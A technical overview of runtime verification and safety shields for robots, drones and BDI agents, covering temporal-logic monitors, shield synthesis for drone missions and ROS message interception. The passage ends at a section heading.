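# Runtime Verification and Safety Shields for Autonomous Robots and BDI Agents

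## Monitors, robot software and BDI agents: the background

Runtime verification checks a computer system while it runs. A program called a monitor reads events from one execution, such as sensor readings or commands, and gives a verdict on whether the execution satisfies a formal property. Runtime enforcement also intervenes when the system is about to violate the property, so that the property still holds. On robots and software agents, the enforcing component is often called a safety shield, or a safety filter if it corrects continuous motion commands such as speeds and joint movements. The system's fallback is what it does after an intervention (stop, retreat, retry or wait).

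Much of the work on runtime monitors and safety shields for autonomous systems concerns robots that run on ROS, the Robot Operating System, and belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which use explicit beliefs, goals and prewritten plans to decide what to do.

### Why check a robot while it runs

Testing and simulation help engineers check that a robot is safe before they switch it on. However, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in their survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, judged these methods insufficient on their own to show that an autonomous robot is correct. Formal verification at design time can provide stronger evidence. In model checking, for example, engineers write a mathematical model of the system, and a tool explores every execution that the model allows, looking for one that violates a required property.

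The number of executions soon becomes unmanageable. In *ROSMonitoring 2.0*, Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues (2024) compare the complexity of model checking and monitoring. A model checker determines whether all of a system's behaviours lie within the set that the property permits, which is typically a PSPACE-complete problem, with no known fast general method. A monitor checks only whether one observed behaviour belongs to that set, and the time this takes grows polynomially with the length of the observation.

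Even with unlimited computing power, a proof about a model would not fully cover how the robot behaves in the world. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (Caldas, Piñera García et al., 2024) points out that robots change their surroundings by acting, and that environments with people in them are especially hard to model. It calls design-time guarantees of correct behaviour impractical or even impossible in such conditions. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty et al., 2026) notes that a system with a valid proof can still fail once the environment departs from the proof's assumptions. A monitor does not need such assumptions because it observes what happens as the robot runs, but it covers only the executions that occur.

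A rover example from *Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2023) illustrates the differences. The rover inspects barrels of nuclear waste. It starts at waypoint 1 and must also inspect a barrel at waypoint 3. The short route goes through waypoint 2 and the longer one through waypoint 4. Suppose the rover must not enter an area of high radiation.

- With design-time verification, engineers model the map, the radiation at each waypoint and the control program before the mission, and a model checker tries every route that the program could choose. If no route meets high radiation, the result holds for all missions in a plant that matches the model. A new leak at waypoint 2 makes it worthless.
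- With runtime verification, a monitor reads the radiation sensor during the mission and reports a violation at the first high reading. The rover drives on unless some other component reacts to the report.
- With runtime enforcement, every drive command passes through a guard on its way to the motors. The guard refuses the command to drive to waypoint 2, and the control program needs a fallback.

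The guard can refuse that command only if it already has data about the radiation, from a map or a forward-looking sensor, for example. In Ferrando and Cardoso's example, the rover gets the reading when it arrives at the waypoint. A guard can then turn the rover back, but the rover has already been exposed. Enforcement can only cut a harm short, not prevent it, unless the guard observes the relevant event before it takes effect.

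Enforcers also differ in what they may do to an execution. In *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2011) trace enforcement to Fred Schneider's security automata, which halt a program as soon as it violates the required property. The later edit automata of Jay Ligatti and colleagues can also suppress and insert events. Designers can compute a shield before the mission from a model of the robot and its surroundings.

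Sarwar and colleagues give the example of a car with a faulty cruise controller. The car in front holds a steady 50 km/h, and the gap must stay above 10 metres. The enforcer's specification permits acceleration only at gaps above 100 metres. At the start the gap is 95 metres and growing. When the controller orders acceleration after one second, the enforcer delays the order by 0.29 seconds, until the gap reaches 100 metres. At 5.22 seconds the gap has shrunk back to 100 metres and the controller has no command ready, so the enforcer inserts one to hold the speed. It suppresses another acceleration at 9 seconds, when the gap is 79 metres, and inserts an order to slow down at 10.67 seconds. Without the enforcer, the same commands take the gap below 10 metres. The enforcer first intervenes when the gap is still more than nine times the required minimum, so how often it intervenes depends far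 more on the 100-metre threshold than on the 10-metre rule.

Verification and enforcement can overlap in practice. Falcone and colleagues give the example of a verification monitor that starts an exception handler when it detects an error, and so changes the execution.

### Traces, formulas and verdicts

A trace is the sequence of events that a monitor has observed so far in one execution. To state which traces are acceptable, developers often use linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced. It adds four operators to ordinary statements about a single event:

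- G *a* ("always"): *a* holds at this event and at every later one.
- F *a* ("eventually"): *a* holds at this event or at some later one.
- X *a* ("next"): *a* holds at the next event.
- *a* U *b* ("until"): *b* holds now or at some later event, and *a* holds at every event before it.

X and U are enough to define the other operators. F *a* is short for "true U *a*", and G *a* means that F (not *a*) is false. The until operator is strong, which means that *a* U *b* is false if *b* never holds, even if *a* holds forever.

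LTL formulas describe infinite traces, whereas a monitor has only a finite beginning. One could redefine the logic for finite traces, but Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, argue for keeping the infinite view, since the behaviour goes on and only the observation stops short. The usual solution is a three-valued reading of LTL by Andreas Bauer and colleagues, which Leucker (2025) restates in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*. For a finite trace *u* and a formula *φ*, the verdict is

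- satisfied, if every infinite continuation of *u* makes *φ* true;
- violated, if every infinite continuation of *u* makes *φ* false;
- not yet known, in all other cases.

The formula G *low* requires all of the rover's radiation readings to be low, and F *done* requires the rover to eventually inspect the barrel at waypoint 3. Suppose the rover takes the long route out and the short route back.

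| Event | G *low* | F *done* |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Low reading at waypoint 1 | not yet known | not yet known |
| 2. Low reading at waypoint 4 | not yet known | not yet known |
| 3. Low reading at waypoint 3 | not yet known | not yet known |
| 4. Inspection at waypoint 3, reading still low | not yet known | satisfied |
| 5. High reading at waypoint 2 | violated | satisfied |
| 6. Low reading at waypoint 1 | violated | satisfied |

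Formula progression yields these verdicts without storing old events. After each event, the monitor rewrites the formula into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. G *low* unfolds into "*low* now, and G *low* from the next event on". A low reading makes "*low* now" true, leaving G *low*. At event 5, "*low* now" is false, so the conjunction is false. F *done* unfolds into "*done* now, or F *done* from the next event on", which stays F *done* through the first three events and becomes true at the fourth.

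Amjad and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that progression agrees with the three-valued verdicts, provided that the monitor recognises every formula that is always true or always false. For example, "X *low* or X not *low*" is true whatever comes next, but a simple rewriting procedure detects this only after one more event. This delay is harmless in a monitor that keeps a log, but an enforcer that detects a violation one event late may already have let the command through.

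A developer can also do the heavy computation before the run. In the construction that Leucker describes, a tool translates the formula and its negation into automata over infinite sequences, and combines them into one finite-state machine with a verdict attached to each state. The monitor then makes a single transition for each new event.

### Why a violation is permanent

At event 6 in the table, the rover's readings are low again, but the verdict on G *low* is still "violated", as the definition requires. Let *u* be a trace with that verdict and *v* any events that follow it. Every infinite continuation of *uv* is also an infinite continuation of *u*, and all continuations of *u* make the formula false, so *uv* has the same verdict as *u*. The same argument holds for "satisfied". Under progression, a formula that has become false stays false because there is nothing left to unfold.

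Better readings later will not clear the verdict, so a guard meant to keep the system running must either block the offending event before it enters the trace or restart the monitor on a new or shortened trace. A developer who considers brief exposure tolerable needs a different formula, such as G (*high* → X *low*), under which each high reading is acceptable if the next one is low.

G *low* is a safety property. If an infinite trace violates a safety property, some finite beginning of that trace already proves the violation, and no later event can repair it. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens. Every finite trace can be extended to satisfy it, so no finite trace can refute it. For the liveness property F *done*, the verdict remains "not yet known" even if the rover drives in circles for a week, because the inspection could still happen. Many properties combine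 safety and liveness, and a classic theorem by Alpern and Schneider, which Amjad and colleagues prove anew, states that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, *low* U *done* splits into the safety property "readings stay low for as long as the inspection has not happened" and the liveness property F *done*. A monitor can detect a violation of the safety property, but it cannot detect that the inspection will never happen.

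A monitor can never reach a verdict on some formulas. One example is G (*request* → F *acknowledge*), a common pattern in specifications, which means that every request is eventually acknowledged. Any finite trace can be extended to satisfy or violate this formula, so the verdict is always "not yet known". Adding a deadline, such as an acknowledgement within three events, turns it into a safety property, and the monitor can report a violation at the third event if no acknowledgement has arrived.

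The difference between safety and liveness properties is even larger for an enforcer. With a safety property, the enforcer has a definite moment to act, just before the event that would violate the property. A liveness property provides no such moment, and blocking events does not make the required one happen. Blocking can even prevent it. For example, an enforcer that holds the rover at waypoint 1 forever satisfies G *low* but ensures that F *done* never comes true.

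Some monitors split "not yet known" into "satisfied so far" and "violated so far", because the single verdict can be unhelpful. Falcone and colleagues favour a finer scale like this. Their example is the requirement that *p* always holds or *q* eventually does. The three-valued verdict is the same after two events with *p* as after one event with *p* and one with neither, although the requirement looks fulfilled only in the first case. Provisional verdicts can change with the next event, which matters if a guard acts on them. The monitor of Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues refuses a request if the verdict on it is a violation, whether provisional or final. That rule would be a poor match for F *done*, which counts as violated so far until the inspection.

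### ROS: where a monitor can stand

ROS is middleware, software that carries messages between a robot's programs. Its current generation is ROS 2. Each program is a node, and the nodes and their connections form the ROS graph (ROS 2 documentation, *Basic Concepts*). A robot normally has many nodes, for instance one for a camera, one for route planning and one for the wheels.

Nodes exchange most of their data over topics. A topic is a named channel on which any node can publish messages, and every node that subscribes to it receives them. According to *Topics* in the ROS 2 documentation, a subscriber generally does not depend on which node sent a message, so developers can replace one publisher with another without changing the rest of the system. When a request needs an answer, a node calls a service on another node and usually waits for the reply, so services should finish quickly.

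Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues use a drone's battery monitoring as a small example. A battery node publishes the remaining charge on a topic. A supervisor node subscribes to that topic and publishes a status on a second one: healthy above 40 per cent, warning between 30 and 40, and critical below 30. When the status changes, the supervisor calls a light panel service to change the colour.

ROS 2 has a third mechanism, the ROS action, for tasks that take too long for a service, such as driving across a building. A client node sends a goal, such as a position on the map, and a server node accepts or rejects it. While the robot drives, the server publishes feedback, and at the end it returns a result. The client can cancel the goal along the way, and the server can abort it. In the simulated turtle example from the ROS 2 documentation's *Understanding actions*, the server aborts an unfinished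 rotation goal when a new one arrives, though other servers might reject the new goal instead. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026) explain in *ROSMonitoring in Action* that one ROS action consists of two topics (feedback and status) and three services (sending the goal, fetching the result and cancelling). A unique identifier for each goal links their messages.

This design offers a monitor two positions. It can subscribe to a topic, as the standard ROS 2 recording tool does. It then receives its own copies of the messages, and the originals reach their destination whatever its verdict. It can also sit between the nodes, which is the only position that permits enforcement. The developer renames the channel at one end so that messages go first to the monitor, which forwards only those it allows. Neither node needs new code for this. For a service, the monitor acts as the server to the client and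 as the client to the real server.

A ROS action is harder to intercept because withholding a message does not always stop the robot. If the monitor suppresses feedback, the client receives nothing, but the robot keeps driving. Once the server has accepted a goal, the monitor must send a cancellation with that goal's identifier to stop the robot.

The trace recorded by a monitor between nodes omits any decision that a node makes internally without sending a message. It can also list events in the wrong order. ROS normally delivers messages on one topic in the order of publication, but messages on different topics can arrive out of order, so a monitor on the drone may receive the status "critical" before the charge reading that caused it. The monitor would then report a false violation of a formula about cause and effect, unless it first sorted the messages by publication time.

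### BDI agents in AgentSpeak and Jason

Intercepting messages does not reveal what happens inside a node. A BDI agent is easier to inspect because its program stores its reasons for acting as data. Its beliefs are what it currently holds true about itself, other agents and the environment. Its goals are the states it is meant to bring about. Its intentions are the plans it has committed to and partly carried out.

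An early architecture of this kind was the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), followed by dMARS. In 1996 Anand Rao condensed the approach into AgentSpeak, an abstract programming language. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) describes Jason, a Java-based interpreter, as a well-known implementation. The programmer supplies the agent's initial beliefs and a library of plans, which hold its know-how. The agent chooses among these plans and does not invent new ones.

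A simplified program for the rover could look like this:

```
fast.

+!inspect_site : fast <- !check(wp1); go(wp2); go(wp3); !check(wp3).
+!inspect_site : true <- !check(wp1); go(wp4); go(wp3); !check(wp3).
+!check(W)     : true <- scan_barrel(W).
```

The belief `fast` means that the operator wants a quick inspection. The three plans below it share the same structure. The triggering event comes before the colon, and here it is the arrival (`+`) of a goal (`!`). The context condition, which the agent's beliefs must meet, is between the colon and the arrow. The plan body follows the arrow and is a sequence of actions such as `go(wp2)`, subgoals such as `!check(wp1)` and, in other plans, changes to the beliefs.

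Jason runs the agent in a reasoning cycle, which Ferrando and Cardoso set out in ten steps. The interpreter processes incoming messages and selects one event. It collects the plans whose trigger matches the event (the relevant plans) and keeps those whose context condition holds (the applicable plans). It selects one of these, usually the first in the program, and adds it to the agent's intentions. It then selects an intention, executes its next step, processes the outcome of any action, and removes whatever has finished.

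Both inspection plans are relevant to the goal `!inspect_site`. Both are also applicable, because `fast` is among the beliefs and `true` always holds. The interpreter chooses the one listed first. That plan's first step is a subgoal, `!check(wp1)`, so the interpreter suspends the inspection plan and places the plan for `check` on top of it. These partly executed plans form the intention stack. When the rover has scanned the barrel, the interpreter removes the `check` plan from the stack and resumes the inspection plan with `go(wp2)`. An agent can have several intention stacks at once, and the interpreter alternates between them.

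The interpreter tests a context condition only when it chooses the plan, so the plan continues even if the condition stops holding halfway through. A programmer can write a separate plan that responds to a high radiation reading, but an external event starts a new intention, and the inspection continues alongside it unless the new plan explicitly interferes. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) treats this as a weakness of the usual plan model, because the reaction is part of pursuing a goal but ends up in a different plan, whose intention has no explicit goal.

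### What happens when a plan fails

Suppose that a wheel jams and `go(wp2)` fails. The plan that contains the action fails with it, and Jason generates a goal-deletion event, `-!inspect_site`. The same event arises if a goal has relevant plans but none of them is applicable. The interpreter handles it like any other event and looks for a plan with a matching trigger. If the developer has written one, it serves as the recovery plan:

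```
-!inspect_site : fast <- go(wp1); -fast; !inspect_site.
```

The rover returns to waypoint 1, drops the belief `fast` and adopts the goal again. Now only the plan with the longer route is applicable. Without the step `-fast`, the interpreter would choose the short route again, and the rover could alternate between failure and recovery indefinitely. Jason supplies only the event, so the developer has to program everything else, including which changes to reverse before a new attempt.

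Older recovery methods require the developer to write less. The most basic is to retry the failed action until it succeeds, which works for a passing obstacle, such as a person in a doorway, but not for a jammed wheel. CANPLAN, another BDI language, has a built-in rule that tries a different applicable plan for the same goal. The developer does not have to write a recovery plan, but the new plan starts from wherever the old one failed. The rover might be halfway to waypoint 2, for example, when the program was written for a start at waypoint 1. Ferrando and Cardoso call these approaches simple and effective, but note that they often need extra expert knowledge from the developer.

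None of them would help the rover with radiation. They all start with a failure, and the interpreter treats `go(wp2)` as successful even if it takes the rover into a contaminated area, because the action did what it was meant to do. A developer could add a check by hand before every step of every plan. A shield on a BDI plan automates those checks and treats a step that would violate the shield's formula as a failure of the plan.

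## A shield computed in advance for a drone mission

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that some properties cannot be enforced by a monitor that can only halt a program just before a forbidden step. Such a monitor has only the events of one execution so far, with no information about later events or what the program would have done in other circumstances. It can therefore enforce a rule only if the rule can be checked on each execution by itself and is a safety property. This excludes liveness properties such as F *done*.

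It also cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody waits for a shared resource longer than a set number of seconds. Halting the program does not stop the clock, so the violation happens anyway. If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, halting works. A drone's battery presents the same problem as the clock, because the drone needs power to stay in the air whether or not its control program is running.

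Schneider also notes that enforcing a stricter rule enforces every weaker one, possibly with serious side effects. For example, a guard that never lets the drone take off prevents it from running out of power in flight, but also prevents it from flying the mission. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, exclude such solutions by requiring an enforcer to be both sound and transparent. An enforcer is sound if its output always satisfies the property, and transparent if it preserves executions that already satisfy the property.

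Ligatti and colleagues' edit automata can suppress a program's events and insert others, which lets them enforce some properties beyond safety. For example, a drone may be required to eventually close its cargo hatch after every opening, written G (*open* → F *close*). A monitor never reaches a verdict on a formula of this form, but an edit automaton can enforce it by holding back *open* until the program issues *close*, then releasing both. Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce all reasonable "infinite renewal" properties, a class that contains every safety property and some liveness properties. *Enforcement Monitoring wrt. the Safety-Progress Classification of Properties* gives a systematic way to build enforcers with a memory from an automaton for the property.

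Holding events back suits programs whose environment tolerates delay, but a hatch that opens and shuts in the same instant cannot deliver a parcel. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) deals with reactive systems, which must produce an output at every time step. Its shield cannot halt the system, delay an output or add a time step. It can only replace an output with another, immediately and without information about what comes next. The method covers only safety properties.

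### Computing the safe states

Shield synthesis automatically constructs a shield before the system runs. Bloem and colleagues treat it as a game between the system and its environment. In each round, the environment chooses an input, the system chooses an output, and the two choices determine the next state. The system loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state. The environment can choose any input, so a winning strategy must avoid unsafe states even under the worst inputs.

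1. The developer writes the property as an automaton and marks its unsafe states.
2. A tool combines the automaton with a model of the environment. Bloem and colleagues need no such model, because they allow every input at every step. For shields around learning agents, the survey by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, requires a model of all the dynamics that matter for safety.
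3. The tool starts with the set of all states that are not unsafe. It removes every state in which some input leaves the system without an output that leads back into the set. It repeats this until nothing more drops out.
4. The states that remain form the winning region, and the shield permits only outputs that lead to a state inside it.

If *F* is the set of states that are not unsafe, the third step computes

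*W*₀ = *F*, and *W*ᵢ₊₁ = the states in *W*ᵢ where, for every input, some output leads to a state in *W*ᵢ.

The sets can only shrink and the number of states is finite, so the computation reaches a fixpoint, a set that another round leaves unchanged.

A drone has *b* units of battery charge and is *d* steps from its base. In each time step it flies one step outward, flies one step back or hovers, and each action uses one unit of charge. A state is unsafe if *b* = 0 and *d* > 0. The environment has no choices in this model.

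The most obvious guard, which refuses a command only if the next state would be unsafe, can act too late. If *b* = 2 and *d* = 1 and the planner orders a step outward, the guard allows it because the next state, *b* = 1 and *d* = 2, is not yet unsafe. From there, flying back would empty the battery at distance 1, and the other two commands are no better. Blocking all three does not help, since a drone with no command still has to hover.

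The fixpoint computation removes this trap in its first round, along with every other state where *b* = 1 and *d* is 2 or more. The second round removes the states where *b* = 2 and *d* is 3 or more, because every command from there leads to a state that the first round removed. Later rounds continue in this way until exactly the states with *b* ≥ *d* remain. The shield applies this condition to the state after the command, so it permits a step outward only if *b* ≥ *d* + 2, and hovering only if *b* ≥ *d* + 1. When *b* = *d*, the drone must fly back at once. The shield must be able to issue that command itself, because a refusal would use up the unit that the drone needs to get home.

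A cautious developer might require *b* ≥ *d* + *m*, where *m* is a safety margin. A drone that starts with 10 units and flies *k* steps straight out has 10 − *k* units left, so it can keep flying out until 10 − *k* = *k* + *m*.

| Margin *m* | Range in steps | Charge at the turning point | Charge back at base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

Every two units of margin reduce the drone's range by one step. If the drone can fly in any direction, the area it can reach is proportional to the square of its range, so it falls to 64 per cent of its zero-margin value at *m* = 2 and 36 per cent at *m* = 4.

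### Offering safe commands or correcting the chosen one

Developers can place a shield before or after the program that makes the decisions. *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen et al., 2020) defines both versions for systems with real-time deadlines. A pre-shield must give the program a list of all safe outputs before it chooses one. A post-shield changes the program's chosen output only if that output would endanger safety. At *b* = 3 and *d* = 2, for example, a pre-shield would let the drone's planner choose between hovering and flying back, while a post-shield would intervene only if the planner commanded a step outward.

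A post-shield works with any program that issues commands, while a pre-shield needs one that can choose from a list. However, the post-shield has to pick the replacement command, and the safety property does not always determine which one. For example, hovering and flying back are both safe at *b* = 3 and *d* = 2.

In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied both designs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Könighofer and colleagues explain that safety is hard to ensure here because an agent without a model of its environment has to try many unsafe actions to learn that they are unsafe. A pre-shield removes those actions from the agent's choices at every step, and a post-shield overwrites them, so the agent can explore safely. The guarantee holds only while the shield stays in place, since training under a shield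 does not prove that the agent would behave safely without it. For continuous commands such as speeds, no general algorithm can compute the most permissive enforcer, so safety filters have to rely on simplifications.

### How long a correction lasts

Bloem and colleagues' 2015 paper requires minimum interference. The shield must leave the system's output alone until a violation is unavoidable in the worst case, and must then change it as little as possible.

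Traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road illustrate the difficulty. The two roads must never have green at the same time, and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one to the other. Suppose the farm road has green and a faulty controller orders green for both roads. The shield can keep the highway red or turn both lights red. The best choice depends on what the controller should have ordered, which the shield cannot observe. The shield therefore tracks every state that a correct output could have led to, and discards states as later outputs contradict them. It counts a second violation only if an output is wrong in all the remaining states.

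In a test, the researchers planted a bug that made the controller switch the green light directly from the farm road to the highway. The shield turned both lights red for one step. The controller's next output, green for the highway, was then legal, so the shield passed it on. If the shield had kept the farm road green instead, it would have had to correct the next output too.

This shield is 1-stabilizing. A *k*-stabilizing shield deviates for at most *k* consecutive steps, starting with the step of the violation. The method assumes violations are rare. If another one occurs before the *k* steps are over, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the property but no longer limits its deviations. The synthesis tool tries *k* = 1 first and raises *k* until it finds a shield or reaches a bound set by the user.

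The tool built the traffic-light shield in a fraction of a second. Nine sets of rules for a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which component of a chip may use a shared connection, were harder. The tool built shields for six of them in 0.1 to 242 seconds, but found none for the other three within an hour. Bloem and colleagues do not expect this to be a problem in practice, because a system usually has few critical properties. The drone study tests that expectation with six mission rules.

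### A surveillance drone and its planner

In *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2016), Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues place a post-shield between a drone's mission planner and its autopilot. A human operator gives high-level orders, such as monitoring a location, and the planner turns them into waypoints. A tired or overworked operator may make mistakes, the planner may have a bug, and a faulty radio link can corrupt a waypoint in transit. The shield checks each waypoint and replaces it if necessary.

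The map has 15 waypoints, with three tall buildings, a restricted zone where flying may be dangerous, and the possible path of an adversary. Two sensors on the ground report nearby targets. The shield has to enforce six rules:

1. The drone flies only between directly connected waypoints.
2. It does not stay where communication is unreliable.
3. It leaves the restricted zone within two time steps.
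4. It visits the adversary's path at most once in any three time steps.
5. After a sensor reports a target, it visits a suitable waypoint within seven steps.
6. After a low-battery signal, it returns to the landing site within ten steps.

The deadlines in the last two rules make them safety properties, which the method can handle. The sixth rule is much cruder than the condition *b* ≥ *d*, because it counts steps from a signal and ignores the battery's charge. It protects the drone only if the signal comes while the battery still has enough power for ten steps.

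Each rule becomes an automaton, and the tool combines these automata before it looks for safe states. Schneider's halting monitors do not need to be combined, because two of them running side by side enforce both rules. But shields that must always issue a command can conflict. For instance, a waypoint that takes the drone out of the restricted zone might lie on the adversary's path, so the tool has to find commands that satisfy all the rules together.

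No *k*-stabilizing shield exists for this mission, whatever the value of *k*. Humphrey and colleagues show why with a short sequence of orders:

- The operator orders the drone to monitor waypoint 12, inside the restricted zone. The planner sends it there through waypoint 11, and the shield accepts both commands.
- The planner orders the drone to stay at 12. The third rule forbids this, so the shield sends the drone to 15.
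- The operator now wants the drone at 13. The planner still works from position 12 and orders a direct flight to 13. No direct connection leads there from 15, so the shield sends the drone to 14 first.
- The operator changes the order back to 12. The planner is now working from position 13, while the drone is at 14. The shield has to deviate again and sends the drone back to 15.

A single forbidden command has put the drone one move behind the planner, and an unlucky series of orders from the operator can keep it there indefinitely. Since *k*-stabilization requires a limit that holds for every possible series of orders, no finite *k* is large enough.

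The problem depends on the model of the planner, whose inputs are the sensor reports and the battery signal but not the drone's position. Autopilots normally report their position to the ground station. A planner that used those reports to start each new route from the drone's true position would end the mismatch after one correction. The impossibility result therefore applies to planners that continue with their old route, and a shield for arbitrary planners has to allow for them.

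### Counting on a cooperative planner

Humphrey and colleagues propose admissible shields, which keep the safety guarantee but relax the promise about recovery. When possible, an admissible shield hands back control within the smallest number of steps that can be guaranteed whatever the planner does. Otherwise, it chooses the correction that allows the quickest recovery if the planner's later commands happen to help. For example, if the drone is at 14 and the planner is planning as if it were at 13, an order to wait at 13 gives the drone time to catch up.

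To compute such a shield, the tool first solves a safety game, which yields all corrections that satisfy the six rules. It then solves a second game on top of the first, in which the shield wins if recovery periods end again and again. In states where the shield can force this, the tool uses the winning strategy. In all other states, it looks for the shortest way to end the recovery, as if the shield could also choose the planner's moves and the sensor inputs. The resulting strategy is admissible in the game-theoretic sense, meaning that no other strategy recovers at least as fast in every case and faster in some.

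An uncooperative planner can therefore prolong the deviation forever, but cannot make the shield break a rule. Humphrey and colleagues consider cooperation a reasonable assumption because operators and planners do not deliberately work against the shield. Admissible shields have no fail-safe mode, and keep working towards recovery if another violation occurs in the meantime.

The experiments measure how long the tool takes on a laptop processor to construct a shield. Besides the map with 15 waypoints, the researchers used maps with 8 and 31. The recovery column in this selection gives the fewest steps in which the shield can recover with the planner's help.

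| Waypoints | Rules | Automaton states | Recovery in steps | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Connections | 9 | 3 | 0.52 |
| 15 | Connections | 16 | 5 | 12 |
| 15 | Rules 1 to 4 | 23 | 5 | 28 |
| 15 | Rules 1 to 3 and one ground sensor | 100 | 6 | 307 |
| 15 | Connections and return to base | 115 | 7 | 690 |
| 31 | Rules 1 to 4 | 38 | 6 | 238 |

Deadlines can add many states to the automaton. Adding rules 2 to 4 to the map of 15 waypoints increases the automaton from 16 states to 23, whereas the ten-step deadline for returning to base increases it to 115, because the automaton has to store how much time is left at each waypoint. In theory, synthesis time can grow exponentially with the number of states. None of the published runs combines all six rules, so the time needed to synthesize the complete mission shield is not known from the study.

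The tool computes the shield before take-off, so 690 seconds is acceptable for a map that stays the same. If the restricted zone moves during the mission, the tool has to compute a new shield. The study includes no flights, so it gives no figures for how often the shield would intervene or how much surveillance time the mission would lose.

A shield can limit average interference as well as the worst case. Pandya and Wakankar (2020), in *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields*, address the criticism that *k*-stabilizing shields cope badly with bursts of errors. Their method minimizes the expected number of deviations over a chosen number of future steps, and developers can combine it with a hard limit such as *k*-stabilization. The method treats all possible inputs as equally likely, which they would rarely be in a real mission.

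### Several drones in a warehouse

With several drones, a shield also has to select which one to correct. If two drones are about to enter the same row of shelves, stopping either of them prevents the conflict. In *Synthesis of Minimum-Cost Shields for Multi-agent Systems*, Bharadwaj, Bloem and colleagues (2019) let the developer assign a penalty to each correction. The penalty can be the same for every correction, rise with the number of drones affected, or be higher for a drone with an urgent task. The shield then minimizes the worst-case total penalty of a deviation, which lasts from the first changed command to the next step without a change.

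Earlier shields assumed a correct system whose outputs are occasionally corrupted from outside. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead expect design flaws, because developers often program each drone for its own task and neglect the rules that apply to the whole group. They assume only that the number of consecutive wrong outputs stays below a fixed bound. If the number reaches that bound, the safety rules still hold, but the guarantee about cost no longer applies.

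The shield was tested on three simulated drones that carry packages in a warehouse with two rows of shelves. Each drone chooses among 17 precomputed flight paths. The drones must keep a minimum distance from each other, and only one at a time may enter a row, charge its battery or drop off a package. No drone may run out of power away from the charging station. Interventions against the orange drone carry a higher penalty than those against the other two, so the shield redirects the others where it can.

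Computing all safe corrections took 3,545 seconds, almost an hour. Finding those with the lowest penalty took another 3,019 seconds for at most two wrong outputs in a row and 9,822 seconds for at most five. The number of game states rose from about 41,500 to 750,000. The researchers give no figures for packages delivered or time lost, so the benefit of the lower penalty remains unmeasured.

A shield that always protects the orange drone may repeatedly leave another drone waiting. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also define fair shields. A fair shield that can choose infinitely often between correcting a given drone and sparing it must spare that drone infinitely often. This liveness requirement rules out permanent neglect but allows a drone to wait through any finite number of conflicts. The reported experiments cover only minimum-cost shields.

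A central shield of this kind also needs to know what every drone is doing. Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2019) see both this and the computation needed to cover all possible behaviours of all agents as significant drawbacks of shields computed at design time. In *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, they synthesize shields at run time instead.

### When the model is wrong

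All these guarantees hold for a model. The battery model charges one unit per step. Suppose that a headwind doubles the cost of the flight home:

- With *m* = 0, the drone turns round at distance 5 with 5 units. After two steps it has one unit left and cannot complete the third.
- With *m* = 2, it turns round at distance 4 with 6 units and runs out one step from the base.
- With *m* = 4, it turns round at distance 3 with 7 units and lands with one unit to spare.

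A margin of 4 looks sufficient only because the battery is small. With a 20-unit battery and the same margin, the drone flies 8 steps out and has 12 units left for a return flight that needs 16. The 100-metre threshold in Sarwar and colleagues' cruise-control example is the same kind of margin, and it also protects only against errors up to a certain size.

A developer who expects wind can include it in the game as a move of the environment, which chooses whether each step uses one or two units of charge. The safe states become those with *b* ≥ 2*d*, for any battery size. Starting with 10 units, the shield lets the drone fly 3 steps out in calm air and 2 against a constant headwind. The guarantee holds for every wind pattern the model allows, but not if a gust makes a step use three units.

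The surveillance shield relies on a similar assumption about movement. Its automaton advances one waypoint per command, so if a headwind delays the drone, the drone will be behind the position stored in the shield. The shield could then approve a flight between waypoints that is legal from the stored position but dangerous from the real one. A longer deadline in one of the rules would not correct this, because the shield would still start its check from the wrong state.

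Könighofer and colleagues survey several ways to deal with incomplete knowledge of the environment. Nils Jansen and colleagues use a shield that computes how likely each action is to keep the system safe and blocks actions whose probability falls below a threshold. Developers can use the threshold to trade safety for performance, but the shield no longer rules out violations, and the probabilities have to be correct.

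Another method computes the shield during operation, looking only a few steps ahead from the current state. This avoids the long computation in advance and suits environments that change. But the method has no guaranteed time limit, so it is meant for systems that can safely wait for the answer, which a drone hovering at *b* = *d* cannot do.

Nathan Fulton and André Platzer handle wrong models with a monitor that checks whether the environment behaves as the safety proof assumes. While it does, the learning agent may take only actions that the proof covers. Once the environment departs from the model, the agent may also try other actions, since the proof no longer shows which ones are safe. If the developer defines a distance between the current situation and the modelled ones, the agent can learn to return to conditions that the proof covers. This makes unsafe behaviour less likely, but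 safety isn't guaranteed until the agent returns to those conditions.

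## ROSMonitoring: rejecting unsafe requests on a mobile robot with an arm

A monitor between ROS nodes checks each message against a property and then forwards or withholds it, so developers can add one to a robot whose software they did not write. Unlike the drone shields, it does not need a model of the mission before take-off. However, it does not look ahead, so it can forward a message that satisfies the property now but leads to a state from which no safe command remains.

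### From ROSRV to ROSMonitoring

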